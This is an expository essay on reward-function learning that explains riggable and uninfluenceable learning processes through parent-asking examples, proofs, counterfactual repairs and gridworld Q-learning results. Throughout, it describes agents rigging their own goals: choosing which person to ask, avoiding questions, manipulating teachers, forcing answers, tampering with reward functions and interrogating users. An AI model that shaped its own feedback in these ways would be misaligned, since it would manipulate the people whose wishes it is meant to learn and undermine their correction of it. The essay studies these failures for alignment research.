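Let $\rho$ stand for a learning process, $\pi$ for a policy, $\mu$ for an environment and $\xi$ for the agent's prior over environments. Then $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ is the probability that the process gives to $R$ after a complete history $h_n$. Reward functions assign numbers, so one can average them, and the average after $h_n$ is

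$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$$

A child who is evenly torn between the two careers has the average $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$, worth 5.5 points.

The process is *unriggable* if, for every history so far $h_m$, the following sum is the same for every policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

To check whether a process is riggable, one stops the agent at some point, lists every way things could continue under a given policy, and averages the reward functions the agent would end up with. The process is riggable if another policy gives a different average.

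The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some $\eta$, a table giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every complete history

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The agent's beliefs about its goal are then its beliefs about which environment it is in, translated by the table. Uninfluenceability requires a fact that the agent could be learning, whereas unriggability is a condition on averages and doesn't require one.

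### Three families

The child's case has four environments: $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$. The first letter is the answer her mother would give and the second is her father's. Armstrong and colleagues try three priors.

| What the child believes | Average goal if she asks her mother | Average goal if she asks her father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and either career is equally likely | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
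| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

If her parents agree, the table $\eta$ is easy to write. It gives $R_B$ in $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ in $\mu_{DD}$. Whichever parent she asks, she learns from the answer which of these two environments she lives in.

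If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she chooses her goal by choosing whom to ask. She will ask her mother, because 10 points are better than 1.

The family in which all four pairs are equally likely is harder to judge. Her choice of parent makes no difference to the averages, yet no table $\eta$ can produce her rule. Suppose there were one. If her mother says "banker", the remaining environments are $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, which are equally likely, and her rule makes her certain of $R_B$. So

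$$\tfrac12\big(P(R_B\mid\eta,\mu_{BB})+P(R_B\mid\eta,\mu_{BD})\big)=1$$

No probability exceeds 1, so $P(R_B\mid\eta,\mu_{BD})$ must be 1. If she asks her father instead and he says "doctor", $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ remain possible and she is certain of $R_D$. By the same reasoning, $P(R_D\mid\eta,\mu_{BD})$ must be 1. The table would have to give both $R_B$ and $R_D$ probability 1 in the same environment, which is impossible, so no such table exists. When her parents disagree, no fact about the world determines her career until she chooses which parent to ask.

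The same calculation works for any prior. Let $p_{BD}$ be the probability of $\mu_{BD}$, and define the others likewise. Asking her mother leads to banking with probability $p_{BB}+p_{BD}$, and asking her father with probability $p_{BB}+p_{DB}$. These are equal only if $p_{BD}=p_{DB}$, so her rule is unriggable only if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. The contradiction above arises whenever either kind has nonzero probability, so the rule is uninfluenceable only if she is sure that her parents agree.

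### What the agent should think along the way

The child's rule gives her a goal only after a complete history. Specifying her opinions before then is harder than it looks. *Reward function learning* (Armstrong, 2018) shows this with a robot that can cook pizzas or wash off mud. Two levers set its goal to one task or the other. The robot does best by cooking two pizzas and then going to push the lever for cooking. Pushing the lever produces no more pizza, but it makes the pizzas the robot has already cooked count toward its goal.

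Suppose that before the robot reaches a lever, cooking has probability 1/2. That number doesn't depend on the robot's plans, but it violates conservation of expected evidence, because the robot is certain to end up with cooking. Starting from 1 instead, because the robot intends to push the cooking lever, fits the reply to the coin example that the agent should have foreseen its own interference. This satisfies conservation of expected evidence, but a robot with the opposite plan would have started from 0. *Reward function learning* calls a process unriggable only if it satisfies conservation of expected evidence and its probabilities don't depend on the policy. No choice of probabilities for the lever robot meets both conditions.

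An unriggable process does not have this problem. The average goal at any point equals the average of its possible next values, and it is the same under every policy. These averages therefore form a martingale whatever the agent does.

### Why a fact is enough

Any uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. To prove it, take a process with a table $\eta$, stop the agent at a history $h_m$, and average its later probabilities for some reward function $R$ under a policy $\pi$:

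$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)\\
&\quad=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)\\
&\quad=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi)
\end{aligned}$$

The first step only changes the order of the sums. The second applies conservation of expected evidence to the claim that the environment is $\mu$. The last line doesn't contain $\pi$, so the policy cannot affect the average probability of any reward function, and therefore cannot affect the average reward function.

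The proof relies on the agent's actions giving it no evidence about the environment beyond the observations that follow them. The probability of a history is a product of two factors, one for how the environment responds and one for how the policy picks actions. The policy's factor is the same in every environment, so it cancels when the agent updates its beliefs.

### From averages back to facts

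Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives each observation the same probability as the original process does and yields the same average reward function after every history. A policy's expected value depends only on those averages, so the same policies are best for both processes.

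For the family in which all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the construction starts from the child's average goal before she asks, $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$. Hearing "banker" from either parent moves this to $R_B$, which is a shift of $\tfrac12R_B-\tfrac12R_D$. Hearing "doctor" produces the opposite shift. The new table $\eta'$ assigns to each environment the starting average plus the shifts for both parents' answers, including the answer of the parent she doesn't ask:

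| Environment | Reward function in the new table |
|---|---|
| $\mu_{BB}$ | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ |
| $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ |

We can check the history MB. The mother's answer leaves $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, each with probability 1/2, so the average is

$$\tfrac12\big(\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D\big)+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D\big)=R_B$$

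The two environments give 14.5 and 5.5 points, which average to 10, the same as $R_B$. The father's answer doesn't affect the average because the child hasn't heard it, and unriggability guarantees that the two shifts it might have caused cancel.

The drawback is that the child no longer learns about the goals she asked about. Under her original rule, a child who hears "banker" from her mother is certain that she should pursue $R_B$. Under the new table, she is undecided between two goals that no parent would recommend: an equal mixture of the two careers, and a goal that rewards success in banking and penalizes success in medicine. She acts as if she were certain of $R_B$ only because these two goals average out to it.

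The table isn't unique. Armstrong and colleagues give another that works equally well, with $2R_B$ if both parents would say "banker", $2R_D$ if both would say "doctor", and zero reward for everything if they would disagree. The theorem shows that some fact could have produced the child's averages, without identifying one that she has access to. Superconditioning similarly shows that some evidence could have produced a change of belief.

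The environments can become as odd as the reward functions. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child says whose will count, and she then sees both notes. She now knows both answers, so no uncertainty remains to average over. If her mother wrote "banker" and her father wrote "doctor", the table must give $R_B$ if she chose her mother and $R_D$ if she chose her father. The theorem still holds, but only after adding twelve impossible environments to the four real ones. In each of those twelve, her choice changes what at least one parent has already written. Representing her rule as learning a fact requires giving most of the probability to these impossible environments.

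### A diary and a ghost

Armstrong added in 2021 that processes which are unriggable but influenceable tend to become riggable when the agent learns more. For example, the child who thinks all four pairs of answers are equally likely might find her mother's diary and become 90 percent sure that her mother would say "banker". She still thinks her father is equally likely to give either answer. Asking her mother now leads to banking with probability 0.9, and asking her father with probability 0.5, so her choice of parent affects the probability again even though her rule has not changed.

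She could plan for this before opening the diary. Suppose she expects it to point to either career with equal probability, and to be 90 percent reliable. She can read it, ask her mother if it points to banking, and otherwise ask her father. Her chance of ending up with $R_B$ is then ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 if she ignores the diary. Adding a diary she can read therefore makes an unriggable process riggable from the start.

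Armstrong contrasts this with a family that has a ghost. The ghost has an opinion about the child's career, and will possess whichever parent she asks and answer through them. There are only two environments, one for each opinion. If they are equally likely, each history has the same probability as before, given whom she asks. But the answers now have a common cause, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child finds the ghost's diary, her probability of hearing "banker" changes by the same amount for both parents, so she gains nothing by choosing between them. The process would also be uninfluenceable if the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand.

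Conserved averages are therefore weak evidence of learning if they balance only while the agent remains ignorant. According to Armstrong, a process that stays unriggable whatever further true information the agent receives is uninfluenceable. This suggests testing a process by telling the agent more about its sources and recalculating the averages. If they balanced only by coincidence, they will usually stop balancing.

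### The two guards again

The definitions also apply to the system that meets two guards and is trying to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. *Learning and manipulating learning* counts asking a guard at random as proper learning, and this holds only if the system cannot pick the guard.

The guards always give opposite answers, so the system is like a child whose parents always disagree. If the system may pick which guard to ask, its process is unriggable only when each guard is equally likely to be the one who would say "cake", and the process is never uninfluenceable. Once the system finds out what either guard would say, it can choose its own goal.

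Suppose instead that somebody has already tossed a coin to select the guard. The result of the toss and the selected guard's answer are now both part of the environment. The table $\eta$ assigns the cake-serving goal to every environment where that answer is "cake" and the other goal to every environment where it is "death". The process is uninfluenceable, which is the formal sense in which asking at random is proper learning. Picking a guard at random isn't enough if the system could have done otherwise, because the definitions compare all the policies open to it.

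But the system learns very little about what humans want. If they prefer cake, the honest guard says "cake" and the liar says "death". If they prefer death, the answers are reversed. In both cases, a guard selected by a fair coin says "cake" half the time, so his answer doesn't change the probability that humans prefer cake. The system has learned a fact that combines the guard's honesty with the human preference, and the goal it adopts matches that preference only half the time, as it would if the system had chosen between cake and death by tossing another coin.

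The careful system, which first establishes who is honest, gets better information but does worse by the definitions. Its loophole was to stop investigating just short of certainty when it expected the honest guard to say "cake". Suppose that serving death would earn it 10 points, serving cake would earn it 1, and its rule gives the two goals equal probability until it has asked. If it keeps investigating and then asks, it will almost certainly end up with cake and 1 point. If it stops early and serves death, its expected score is ½ × 10 = 5. These two policies lead to different average goals, so the process is riggable.

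Armstrong's remedy is to redefine the system's goal as whatever the honest guard would have said if the system had asked him immediately. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that will be written in an envelope in an hour. The agent can choose its own goal by writing the reward itself, which it could not do if the reward had been written an hour ago. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it can still write a note, but it learns nothing about its goal from that note.

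### Manipulation without moving the average

An agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide its side, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it may take an action that swaps the goals but not the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this process is unriggable, because the agent is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win whether it swaps or not. It will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

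Uninfluenceability protects against this less than it seems to. It seems to rule this out because, if the coin will land heads, the table $\eta$ would have to list a white win as the agent's goal if it doesn't swap and a black win if it does. But by the converse theorem, some uninfluenceable process has the same average reward function as the chess process after every history, so an agent built to follow it would also swap and lose on purpose. That process requires environments in which the agent's decision to swap changes how the coin lands. Uninfluenceability therefore helps only if we also require plausible environments and the original goals.

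Jessica Taylor's example of a forced answer raises the same problem for a system that asks people what they want. Suppose the system gives equal probability to a woman naming either of two tasks, but she is slow to decide. It could wait, or it could force her to answer at random. Either way, each task becomes the system's goal half the time, so the averages match.

The system also has an incentive to force her to answer. Suppose the task she wants is worth 10 points and the other is worth nothing. If the system acts without an answer, it earns 5 points on average. After a forced answer, it expects to earn 10, just as it would after a considered one, but measured by her real wishes it still averages only 5. By Good's theorem, free information never makes a decision worse, but here the system counts the benefits of information without having received any.

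A rule that accepts both kinds of answer is influenceable. A rule can be uninfluenceable if it counts only her considered answer. As with the diary, extra information shows the difference. If she would freely have named the first task, waiting always leads to that goal, but forcing an answer leads to it half the time.

### Passing the test without learning

Uninfluenceability doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the right thing, or anything at all. *Reward function learning* makes this point explicitly with a robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant's answer is random but already fixed. "Ask the adult and obey" is uninfluenceable, but so are "ask the adult and do the opposite" and "ask the infant and obey". A process that gives the robot the same goal whatever happens is also uninfluenceable.

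In a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, the researcher Koen Holtman uses the fixed goal to raise an objection. His example is a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles and that has probability 1 after every history. The agent cannot influence this goal, so the process passes both tests, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. Holtman concludes that the mathematical property does not have the effect its name suggests and that this line of research is probably a dead end, though he thinks an agent might be better with the property than without it.

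His example is good, but it concerns what the goal rewards rather than how the agent acquired it. The smile agent manipulates the teacher because its goal rewards smiles, and it has no learning process to manipulate. Uninfluenceability can show that an agent did not choose its goal, but we need a separate argument to show that the agent learned something and that the goal is good.

Holtman wants a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, so that designers can keep the agent from having reasons to change that state of mind. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) takes a related approach. The agent works out the best action in an imagined world that deliberately differs from the real one, then performs that action in the real world. Designers can use this method to let people correct the agent's reward function through a terminal,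 while suppressing the agent's incentive to manipulate the corrections.

Holtman also worries in his comment that if an agent can influence its goal, a prior under which it cannot must contain strange assumptions about the world, which could make the agent behave dangerously or wastefully. He says he tried to find a simple example of this but failed. The impossible environments in the proof of the converse come close, since they include worlds in which choosing a parent rewrites existing notes.

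### Preferences as hidden facts

Some of Armstrong's readers thought the whole problem came from a poor choice of model. *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) had questioned whether learning is all that happens in inverse reinforcement learning or in its cooperative version (CIRL), in which a person and a machine pursue a reward function that only the person knows. One reply, apparently from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, treated a person's preferences as a hidden fact that is fixed before the machine first acts and that causes what she says and does. The machine then uses her words as evidence about that fact. Such a process is uninfluenceable by design, because the table $\eta$ lists her preferences in each environment.

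The reply also argues that a machine of this kind has no motive to manipulate what she says. Suppose it could make her say that she prefers death to cake. If it understands that it caused her words, it learns nothing about her wishes from them. If it doesn't understand this, it has no reason to try to change what she says. Manipulation would require someone to dictate how the machine responds to her words, or to make her preferences causally dependent on its actions. The reply suggests that nobody would design a machine either way.

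Armstrong answered that the machine also needs a model of how preferences lead to words, and that this model may be wrong. Suppose the model assumes that people are perfectly rational and that whatever they say about themselves is true. The machine predicts that a man with a gun to his head will say he is extremely happy if told to. A sensible model would attribute his words to the gun, but this one implies that he likes being threatened, which gives the machine a reason to threaten him. The machine is right that the threat would make him say he is happy, but wrong that his words would be true.

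The same thing happens with a person who will keep taking heroin if somebody gives it to her but will never seek it out. A model in which people always act in their own best interest implies that she wants heroin once somebody has forced it on her. This preference is a fixed fact in the model that the machine cannot influence, so the process passes the formal test even though the machine may still force heroin on her.

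Armstrong's critics could fairly answer that this objection is about bad models of people, which any method of inferring preferences has to face. But it does limit what the hidden-fact approach can guarantee. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse agents of this type, which they call direct learners, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence what people tell it is to make that information reveal more about their intended goal. Yet the agent never observes that goal, so it cannot learn from data how people's words depend on it, and a designer has to specify the relationship. One common choice is to assume that people act more or less rationally, but this may not hold for data that the agent has tampered with.

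Collecting more revealing information can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcibly interrogate someone to learn more about her preferences. This would not bias her answer, so it violates neither of the formal conditions.

Their paper describes a process as uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process unriggable. The two groups' models correspond closely. Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, matches the models part by part and finds that the groups' diagrams of an uninfluenceable process look even more alike than their general diagrams.

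The cooperative version may also leave out the action that causes concern. A comment in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* points out that in that model the person and the machine both know the full state of the world, but only the person knows her preferences. Her mind therefore cannot be part of the state, and the model cannot describe an action that changes it. A reply accepts the criticism but calls it minor, arguing that a machine can hardly be expected to work out what a person wants if she cannot do so herself.

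Whether people's preferences exist before anyone asks about them is harder to settle. In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong says that when a machine asks someone what she wants, it learns about her preferences, she learns about them too, and she forms new ones. He thinks this last effect is unavoidable, because what people want is messy and incomplete, and that it also gives the machine an opportunity to manipulate them. He sees no clear line between manipulating someone and helping her sort out what she wants. If he is right, the table $\eta$ has nothing to refer to for the preferences that the question creates. Others reply that a person's values are already implicit in how her brain works, and that otherwise she would have no reason to care where her reflections led.

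A commenter in the same discussion offers a more practical defence, which is to have the machine ask only questions whose answers it cannot predict. It then gains nothing from a question designed to get a particular answer. Armstrong accepts that this works if the machine asks because it needs information. It fails if the machine's rule treats a "yes" as permission, because the machine may then gain from asking a question whose answer it already knows. The child's rule works this way, since only an answer she has actually heard can settle her career.

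Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Meeting their conditions therefore means settling a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. *Reward function learning* allows that a little rigging may be acceptable in a process that is good in other ways, but leaves open how to measure the rigging.

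## Simulated agents that ask for advice

Rigging matters most when the agent has something to gain from it. Measuring the gain takes a score for each policy, and an agent that is still learning its goal has no settled goal to score by. Armstrong and colleagues use the goal the agent ends up with. The *value* of a policy π for a learning process ρ is the reward the agent can expect under whichever reward function it finally "learns":

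$$V(\rho,\pi,\xi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n)$$

The inner sum scores a complete history by each reward function and weights each score by the probability that the process gives that function after that history. The outer sum averages the results over the histories that the policy might produce. For the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor", asking her mother has value 10 and asking her father has value 1.

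The inner sum gives one number for each history, so it is a reward function. An agent that maximises the value of its learning process therefore acts exactly like an agent that started with this combined function and had nothing to learn. In the child's case, the function pays 10 for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor". A girl who likes being told "banker" would ask the same parent, but her goal is fixed, whereas the other child picks her goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the combined function isn't enough to determine whether a process is riggable, which is why they assess the process and not the agent's behaviour.

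### Giving up reward for certain

Rigging is easier to see when the agent loses points by doing it. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whatever her goal turns out to be.

| | She asks her mother | She asks her father |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by $R_B$ | 9 | 10 |
| Scored by $R_D$ | 0 | 1 |

Asking her father scores higher under either reward function. But if she asks her father, he will say "doctor" and she will score 1, while if she asks her mother, she will hear "banker" and score 9, so she asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*, meaning that some other policy is sure to do better by every reward function the process could give her.

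They prove that a value-maximising agent with an unriggable process never does this. Suppose the child faces the same penalty but thinks all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Asking her mother now earns 9 or 0, averaging 4.5, and asking her father earns 10 or 1, averaging 5.5, so she asks her father.

The proof uses a threshold for each reward function, somewhere between the two policies' scores. Here the thresholds could be 9.5 for $R_B$ and 0.5 for $R_D$. Asking the father scores above both thresholds, and asking the mother scores below both. If both policies lead to each goal half the time, they have the same average threshold of 5, so asking the father must have the higher value. If the child can rig the process, the two policies have different thresholds. Asking her mother earns 9 against a threshold of 9.5, and asking her father earns 1 against a threshold of 0.5. She prefers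 to ask her mother because 9 is more than 1, even though it is below the threshold.

The converse relies on *relabelling*, which replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. An answer that led to $R_B$ now leads to its replacement, and a mixture of two reward functions becomes the same mixture of their replacements. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

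Their method of building the relabelling is easy to follow in the child's case, without the penalty. Her mother will still say "banker" and her father "doctor", but these answers now lead to two invented goals:

| | She asks her mother | She asks her father |
|---|---|---|
| Goal after hearing "banker" | 1 | 2 |
| Goal after hearing "doctor" | −1 | 0 |

Both goals give her one point more for asking her father than for asking her mother. But asking her father gives her the "doctor" goal and a score of 0, while asking her mother gives her the "banker" goal and a score of 1, so she asks her mother. For a longer process, the proof applies the same construction at the last point where the agent's choice can still shift its average goal.

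The theorem guarantees only that some relabelling has this effect. With the original rewards and no penalty, the child gives up nothing, because $R_B$ gives 10 whichever parent she asks. A riggable process may therefore never lead to a sacrifice with its actual goals, though it might with different ones. The theorem also suggests how to distinguish the child from the girl who likes hearing "banker" by their behaviour. Some replacement goals would make the child sacrifice reward, but no replacement for the girl's fixed goal would make her do so. An experimenter can rewrite goals easily in a simulation, though not in a person.

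### What the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and their simulation compares agents with and without this repair. The repair is the one in the envelope example, where the agent follows what would have been written if nobody had switched it on.

To apply this generally, a designer picks a fixed default policy, which I'll write as $\pi_0$. For each environment, one imagines the agent following the default to the end and applies the original rule to the history that results:

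$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

This assigns a goal to each environment, as uninfluenceability requires, without reference to the agent's real actions. If the default is for the child to ask her mother, the child's goal is whatever her mother would say. She may still ask her father, but his answer only counts as evidence about what her mother would say.

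### Parents on a grid

The simulation takes place on a grid four squares wide and three high. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies just north of the start and a stethoscope just south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under $R_B$, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under $R_D$, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

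The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its goal. Unlike the child, it can skip asking, which leaves its goal an even mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$. This gives 36 states, one for each combination of twelve squares and three possible goals.

The agents learned by *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of the total future reward for taking each action in each state. After each action, it shifts that action's estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state. The agents explored at a rate of 0.1, so they sometimes tried an action other than the best-looking one, and each episode lasted at most ten steps. Armstrong and colleagues ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each set-up.

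They compared a standard agent, which uses the original rule, with a counterfactual agent, whose default is to walk east to the mother. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal for both. In the table, "nominal" reward is the reward the standard agent expects according to the goal it ends up with, and "true" reward is the reward it expects according to the mother's answer.

| What the parents will say | Standard agent, nominal | Standard agent, true | Counterfactual agent |
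|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (riggable) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (riggable) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely (unriggable but influenceable) | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely (uninfluenceable) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent takes five turns because it first walks to the mother to hear an answer it could have predicted. Under its rule, only an answer it has heard can make $R_B$ certain. Going straight north would earn 9.9 instead of 9.5 by $R_B$, and −0.1 instead of −0.5 by $R_D$, so the detour is a sacrifice with certainty, even with no added penalty. An observer might well think the agent that asks first is the better learner.

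When both parents are sure to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them, because asking would commit it to $R_D$ and at most 0.7 points. If it doesn't ask, half its goal is still $R_B$, so it takes the money. By its own count it scores 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the turn. Under $R_D$, the goal either parent would have given it, it scores −0.1. This case is riggable because the agent can choose not to ask. If it had to ask one of these parents, it would hear "doctor" whatever it did, and the process would be uninfluenceable.

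When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The trip takes three turns, so the agent counts its reward as 9.7 or 0.7, depending on his answer, for an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, in which case the agent collects the wrong object and its true reward is −0.3. Its true average is therefore ½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the five-turn trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

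If the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and do as he says, and there is no gap between them. The standard agent behaves the same way when the parents may disagree, so an observer can't tell from its route whether the father's answer reveals a fact about the goal or determines what the goal is.

### How much depends on the mother

The "true" rewards depend on the decision to treat the mother as right, and nothing in the grid requires that decision. If we treat the father as right instead, and all four pairs are equally likely, the agent that asks the father truly earns 5.2 and the agent that obeys the mother earns ½ × 5.0 + ½ × (−0.5) = 2.25, so the ranking reverses. The standard agent still has a bad reason for asking the father. It chose him because he was nearby, and it would have chosen the mother if she had been nearer, whichever of them was right.

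The other failures don't depend on this choice in the same way. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent that refuses to ask does badly by either standard. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent's wasted walk becomes a worse mistake if the father is right, because the agent collects the money and earns −0.5 when it could have gone straight to the stethoscope for 0.9.

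The sizes of the gaps also depend on the numbers the designers chose. If the stethoscope were worth 6 instead of 1, an agent whose parents would both say "doctor" could earn 5.7 by asking the father and obeying him, but only 4.9 by going straight to the money. This agent would ask whenever the stethoscope was worth more than 5.2.

Anyone can work out the best policies in this grid by hand, using the sums above. The runs show that an ordinary learning algorithm also finds them by trial and error, without being programmed to avoid questions or favour the nearer parent. This is good evidence that the failures follow from the definitions and don't require an unusually cunning agent. The runs don't show how often real learners fail in these ways, because the designers chose the rule, the rewards, the distances and what the parents would say. The agents also had many episodes to discover where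 each answer leads, whereas the theory is about an agent that learns its goal and pursues it within a single life. Such an agent would have to foresee the answers from what it already knew.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest trying these methods on common benchmark problems to see how general the failures are. They also warn that a small change to the environment can make a process open to manipulation, citing an example from *Rigging is a form of wireheading*. In that example, a bot guards the secret parts of a forum. It checks whether users have a right to enter by asking for a password, and it earns a reward for admitting those who do. The bot therefore has an incentive to tell users the password while nominally asking them for it. A designer who assumed the bot could only ask for the password would see no problem with this reward. How often deployed systems shape the feedback they learn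 from is an empirical question that gridworld experiments cannot answer.

### What the repair costs

The counterfactual agent does well on the grid partly because its designers chose a useful default. If the default had been to walk straight to the money, the agent would never have asked either parent in the imagined episodes, and its goal would have been an even mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ in every environment. That process would also be uninfluenceable, but the agent would ignore both parents and take the money. The repair makes the goal independent of the agent's actions, but the designer still has to choose a default under which the agent would have learned something from someone.

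One can also repair a process by algebra alone, which is less demanding but achieves less. Armstrong and colleagues show that adding a correction to the agent's goal after each action can make any process unriggable. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. A child who asks her father then adds $\tfrac12R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ to the goal he gives her. If he says "banker", she ends up with $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$, which rewards her for doing badly in medicine. Her average goal is now $R_B$ whichever parent she asks, so the process is unriggable. But an unriggable process can still allow manipulation, as the example of the chess player who swaps goals shows.

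Everitt and colleagues analyse the counterfactual repair using an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake, and visiting the user corrects it to reward diamonds. The agent can also alter the reward function itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent would alter it to reward both objects, then collect both. If the default is to go to the user and stay there, a counterfactual agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that she would have chosen diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

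This has an advantage over treating the user's preferences as a hidden fact, because the designer doesn't have to specify how those preferences produce the user's words. The agent can learn from experience to predict the user's corrections, if they work the same way in the real world as in the imagined one. But Everitt and colleagues warn that predicting them can take a lot of computation, and that the agent, like a direct learner, may still seek information in harmful ways.

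The agent may also ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. Suppose the mother would have said "banker", but changes her mind after watching her daughter bandage a neighbour's knee. If the daughter would never have met the neighbour under the default policy, her goal is still banking, despite her mother's better-informed advice.

Counting the mother's new answer would bring back the original problem, because her daughter can affect what she sees. A daughter who wanted to be a banker could influence the answer by avoiding injured neighbours. This is the difficulty with letting people modify a process while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that "almost unriggable" compromises that are easier to modify might be possible, but they don't construct one.

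Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent plan as if its current learning process will never change, even though people may replace it. The agent then has no motive to prevent the change, so people can switch off the counterfactual method if it starts to cause trouble. Simpler agents that consider only their current reward function already show the weakness of planning this way. Because they don't prepare for a new goal, they may be unable to achieve it when they receive it.

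## What choices alone can establish

Armstrong and colleagues wrote down the child's rule for turning answers into goals, but an observer who watches her pick a parent sees only what she does. He can't tell whether she is learning what to pursue, whether her tastes are changing, or whether she had one fixed goal all along.

### A fixed goal that fits any learner

An agent that maximises the value of its learning process acts as if it had always wanted the combined reward function, $R^\rho$, which scores each history by the goal that history leads to. Armstrong and colleagues remark in a footnote that this function does not determine whether a process is riggable, and the child's case proves it. Her combined function depends on the answer she hears and not on her beliefs about her parents, so it is the same whether her process is uninfluenceable because they agree or riggable because she knows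 which parent will give which answer.

Knowing her beliefs as well wouldn't help the observer. A second process could give $R^\rho$ probability 1 after every history. Its goal never varies, so it is uninfluenceable, and its combined function is also $R^\rho$. For any riggable process, some agent that learns nothing would therefore pass both formal tests and make the same choices. The same construction imitates a genuine learner, and also a girl whose tastes shift towards whatever career a parent names, if she plans to please her later self.

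The imitation works only if the fixed goal assigns value to what a parent says. Suppose the child may enter either career after hearing the answer, and the observer assumes that she cares only about careers. If she goes into banking after "banker" and medicine after "doctor", no fixed ranking of the two careers explains both choices, unless she also learns something about the jobs from the answers. The observer can then rule out the fixed goal, but he still has to decide whether the answer informed her or changed her preferences.

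### Steak, fish or both

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who first picks a menu and later picks one item from it. Suppose a woman is booking a table for tomorrow and can choose a restaurant that serves steak, one that serves fish, or one that serves both. If she were sure she would want steak, the fish would add nothing. Someone with a *preference for flexibility* ranks every menu at least as high as any menu made from only some of its items, and may prefer a menu with both dishes to a menu with only one.

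Kreps's theorem needs one more condition. If adding some dishes to a menu gains her nothing, adding them must still gain her nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. With finitely many dishes, her ranking of menus meets both conditions exactly when some set of states $S$ and some utilities $U$ reproduce it through the formula

$$V(A)=\sum_{s\in S}\max_{z\in A}U(z,s)$$

Each state $s$ is a possible future taste, and she expects to pick the dish on menu $A$ that best suits the taste she turns out to have. The utilities already include the weight of each state. Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, steak is worth 10 to her and fish 2. In the other, steak is worth 4 and fish 8. A steak restaurant is then worth 7, a fish restaurant 5, and a restaurant with both 9.

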